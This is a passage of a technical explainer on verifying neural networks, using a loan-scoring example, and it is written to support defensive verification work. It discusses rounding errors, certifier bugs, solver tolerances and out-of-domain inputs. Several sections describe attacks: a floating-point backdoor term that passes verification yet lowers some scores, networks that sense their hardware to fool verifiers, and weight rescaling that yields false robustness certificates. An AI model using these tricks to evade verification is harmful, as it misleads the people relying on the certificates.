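Excluding identical inputs from the search wouldn't help. For robustness and for monotonicity in a continuous feature, two inputs that differ by a billionth allow almost the same gap. For fairness with a yes-or-no attribute, the MIP compares the highest permitted output for a person with the lowest for their counterpart with the other value, and vice versa. Adding the two conditions shows that the widths of the two ranges of permitted outputs sum to at most 2ε, so they still average at most ε.

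The MIP needs some information about how the two embeddings relate. For fairness, the developer could give the protected attribute to the bound networks but not to the backbone. The two people in a pair would then have the same backbone output, so the MIP could use one unknown embedding for both and clip it with each person's own limits. This would still be sound and wouldn't require evaluating the backbone, and identical people would now get identical outputs. The permitted span could be wide as long as the attribute moved the limits only slightly.

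The same change is possible for monotonicity if the backbone receives only the features without a monotonicity requirement, since the two inputs being compared have the same values for those features. An exact guarantee with ε = 0 would then no longer make the backbone useless. Francobaldi and colleagues tested neither variant, so it is unclear how well such networks would train.

Robustness is harder because every feature can change. The MIP would need a limit on how far the backbone's output can move when the input moves by δ. In the worked example, limiting the change in the second neuron's output to 0.2 would lower the bound from 0.7 to 0.4. Layers with a limited slope provide such a limit, but a network built from them has a robustness guarantee without SMiLE. A difference-tracking verifier could provide one for an ordinary backbone, but the computation needed for the check would then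 grow with the backbone, which SMiLE is designed to avoid.

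## Do the proofs still hold for the network as it runs on a computer?

Nearly all the proofs so far treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, about seven significant decimal digits in the usual 32-bit format, and rounds the result of almost every addition and multiplication, so it computes a slightly different function. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can break a property that holds with no margin, and someone who controls the weights can make the difference large.

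### Rounding and the order of additions

Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits. In the worked example, two applicants with income 0.92 and ages 0.14 and 0.20 should both score 1.84:

| Age | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.06, rounded to 1.1 | 0.78 | 1.88, rounded to 1.9 |
| 0.20 | 1.12, rounded to 1.1 | 0.72 | 1.82, rounded to 1.8 |

The older applicant gets the lower score, so the network is no longer monotonic. The same thing happens in 32-bit arithmetic, where raising the age slightly can lower the score by about 0.0000002.

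The order of additions affects the result too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, because the format can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1, which is the correct sum.

An attacker can turn this into a backdoor by adding the term −3·ReLU(x2 − D) to the score, where D is the result of that sum. In exact arithmetic, D is 1 and x2 is never above 1, so the term is always 0 and a verifier correctly proves that the score is monotonic. On the computer that adds from left to right, D is 0 and the score falls by 3·x2. Two applicants with income 0.6 and ages 0 and 0.2 should both score 1.2, but the older one now scores 0.6. A test on a machine that uses 64-bit arithmetic or adds in another order would not reveal the problem.

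*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* showed that an attacker can exploit round-off errors to make a network less robust than a complete verifier calculates. In the later *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect where they are running from the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. With these networks, they could mislead every verifier they tested. Some verifiers round their bounds outwards so that the bounds always contain the exact output, but this doesn't help because the deployed network doesn't produce the exact output.

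### Certifiers that underestimated the slope

A margin certificate is valid only if the Lipschitz bound is not too low. The certifier that Leino and colleagues released for their GloRo networks estimated each layer's norm by *power iteration*. This method starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by the layer's weight matrix and then its transpose, and measures how much the layer stretches the result.

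A layer that doubles the first of two features and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. Starting from the vector (0.1, 1), power iteration estimates the norm as 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and then 1.98. The estimates approach 2 from below, so stopping early gives a norm that is too small. If the starting vector is (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 however many iterations are run.

Tobler and colleagues also found three faults in the program itself:

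- **Small weights.** The program rescales the vector after each step and adds 10^-9 to its length to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights, this lowers the estimate. An attacker can shrink one layer's weights and enlarge the next layer's to match, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged.
- **Ties.** If all logits were equal, the program certified the label at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.
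- **Rounding.** For a network with extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz constant was 0, so every label counted as robust.

Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the first fault on an ordinary digit classifier by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly labelled and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but the team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

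Their replacement uses *Gram iteration*, which approaches the norm from above. It multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, then repeats this with each result. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the norm, and undoes each multiplication with one more square root. For the layer above, this gives 2.24 with no multiplication, 2.03 after one and 2.001 after two, so stopping early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

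They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code issues only valid certificates. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra and covers ReLU networks without biases. The program computes with exact fractions, which makes finding the norms slow: 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The norms only have to be found once per network, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. The share of the digit classifier's test images that could be certified fell only from 95.76% to 95.74%.

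The proof still assumes that the network computes its logits exactly. The certifier's own arithmetic is exact, but the network's isn't.

### Allowing for rounding in the certificate

A Lipschitz bound is usually higher than the true slope, which might leave enough room for rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on the three image classifiers from the Dafny work. A search found certified inputs with a neighbour that the classifier labelled differently, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found no failures.

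The result changed when the attacker controlled the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the Dafny certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates. These counts are minimums, since the attack can miss failures. This risk is much lower for a lender that trains its own network than for one that downloads a network with its certificates.

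A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem. With two-digit rounding, 1.049 becomes 1.0 and 1.051 becomes 1.1, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.1. Inputs even closer together can still end up 0.1 apart, so no constant is large enough. Murray instead keeps the constant K of the exact network and adds two allowances for rounding. The gap between the logits must exceed

K·δ + E_centre + E_ball.

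E_centre bounds the rounding error in the gap at the given input, and E_ball bounds it at every input within δ. For an applicant with a gap of 0.2, K = 2 and δ = 0.09, the ordinary check passes with a margin of 0.02 (0.2 − 2 × 0.09). The new check gives no certificate if E_centre + E_ball is 0.02 or more.

Murray first checks that no number becomes too large for the format, then derives the allowances layer by layer from the sizes of the weights and of the numbers passing through. Before deployment, the developer can tighten the allowances by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit values differ. The table gives the share of test inputs certified.

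| Data set | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS particle data | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
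| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are long vectors and its radius is small. The allowances grow with the length of the input, while K·δ grows only with the radius. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture but loses little.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. It also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proven limit on the rounding error, which cuts the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from hours to 19.5 seconds. ERAN, a local verifier that also accounts for rounding, did much worse in its 32-bit mode. On four of five image classifiers, it verified a correct label for at most 0.02% of test images.

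Murray checked the theory with a proof checker, but not the Python program that applies it. The theory assumes standard rounding after each operation, so it doesn't cover hardware routines that combine operations. It also excludes the sigmoid and tanh activation functions. The certifier certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

One could also try to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems based on neural network code. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest.

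### What a solver means by "no violation"

MIP solvers also round, so they count a constraint as satisfied if it is off by no more than a small tolerance. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a manual page for a widely used solver, the default is 0.000001 for ordinary constraints and 0.00001 for variables that must be whole numbers. The largest violation of monotonicity in the worked example is 0, but the solver may return a tiny positive number. The user has to treat such numbers as 0, so "no violation" means none above a small threshold.

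The tolerance can cause larger errors inside the network's encoding. One constraint for a ReLU neuron is z ≤ U·a, where z is the neuron's output and a is 0 if the neuron is off. If the developer sets the upper limit U to a million to be safe, a neuron that is supposedly off can output almost 10, because the solver accepts a = 0.0000099999 as 0. With U = 2, it could output only about 0.00002. Such errors add outputs that the network can't produce, so they may lead to a false counterexample, which the user can detect by running the network.

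A false proof is harder to notice. A verifier concludes that the property holds if the solver reports that the search for a counterexample is "infeasible", but the solver can be wrong. In an example from Gurobi, changing the units of a problem's variables by factors of up to 100 million made the solver stop with "Infeasible or unbounded model", although the problem still had a solution. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* also says that the company can't provide a mathematical proof that a MIP solution is optimal.

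Developers can reduce the risk by rescaling the features, keeping the limits L and U tight and proving slightly more than they need. To prove monotonicity, for example, they can require the smallest slope to be at least 0.001 instead of 0. This protects against solver errors smaller than that margin, but the result still depends on the solver making no larger ones.

### Designs that rounding affects less

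A limit of ε on the change in score still holds after rounding if the proof keeps the change in the exact score far enough below ε. If exact scores differ by at most 0.19 and rounding changes each by at most 0.001, the computed scores differ by at most 0.192. Exact monotonicity allows no such margin, because any fall in the score violates it.

Non-negative weights avoid the problem. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (Mikaitis, 2023) proves that sums and weighted sums stay monotonic under the standard rounding rules for any fixed order of additions. Rounding can make two different numbers equal but can't swap their order. ReLU doesn't round, so a ReLU network with non-negative weights is exactly monotonic under these conditions. The same reasoning covers the layers of Sartor and colleagues, because every step in them also preserves order.

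It doesn't cover designs that rely on cancellation. The slope-plus-linear-term method lets one part of the score fall as long as another rises at least as fast, but rounding can make the fall larger than the rise, as it did for the two applicants with income 0.92. Making the linear term slightly steeper helps but can't rule out a fall in the score between two very close inputs.

Even with non-negative weights, the activation and the hardware matter:

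- **Activation.** SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always rises in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. At the second input, the computer rounds the denominator up from 16.0000029 to 16.0000038, which outweighs the rise in x.
- **Hardware.** Some chips add many numbers at once, and drop digits that are small compared with the largest number. On an NVIDIA A100, Mikaitis added eight ones to 33,554,430 and got 33,554,436. Adding them to 33,554,432 gave 33,554,432, so raising one number by 2 lowered the sum by 4.

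A network that never receives the protected attribute still passes the narrow fairness test under any rounding if the computer performs the same operations in the same order for both people.

Rounding is a slightly bigger problem for layers meant to preserve length, because their stored weights are rounded too. Rounded to two decimals, the matrix for a 45-degree rotation has entries of 0.71 and −0.71 and a norm of 1.004 instead of 1. The developer should therefore compute the norm from the stored weights, not from the formula that produced them.

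### Inputs outside the declared domain

A proof over a box doesn't cover inputs outside it, even if the arithmetic is exact. Suppose the lender converts ages from 20 to 80 years into values of x2 from 0 to 1, and its form records a missing age as −999. The conversion turns −999 into about −17, which is outside the box. The monotonicity proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover applicants who leave their age blank. Such an applicant with the lowest income gets a score of about 17, while nobody inside the box scores above 2.

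The lender can reject such forms or clip each feature to its declared range. Clipping never reverses the order of two values or moves them further apart, so monotonicity and global robustness then hold for every numerical input. The score may still be inappropriate, though. Clipping treats the applicant with no recorded age as a 20-year-old and gives a score of 0, so it would be better to ask for the age again. Treating an 82-year-old applicant as 80 seems reasonable.

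The range check must handle "not a number", a special value that often marks missing data. Every comparison of size with this value is false, so a program that rejects values below 0 or above 1 lets it through. The program can exclude it by accepting only values that are at least 0 and at most 1.

The guarantee also depends on the steps that turn a form into the network's inputs. If incomes from 20,000 to 100,000 become values from 0 to 1, then δ = 0.1 means a difference of 8,000. If the lender first rounds incomes to the nearest 10,000, then 44,999 and 45,001 become 40,000 and 50,000. These are 0.125 apart after rescaling, so the robustness proof doesn't cover this pair.

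Monotonicity still holds after that kind of rounding, but it can fail if one entry on the form affects several features. If the network receives both income and the ratio of debt to income, a rise in income changes both, because it lowers the ratio. The proof holds the ratio fixed, so it doesn't show that a higher income never lowers the score. The developer also has to prove that the score never falls when the ratio does, or else include the calculation of the ratio in the function being verified.
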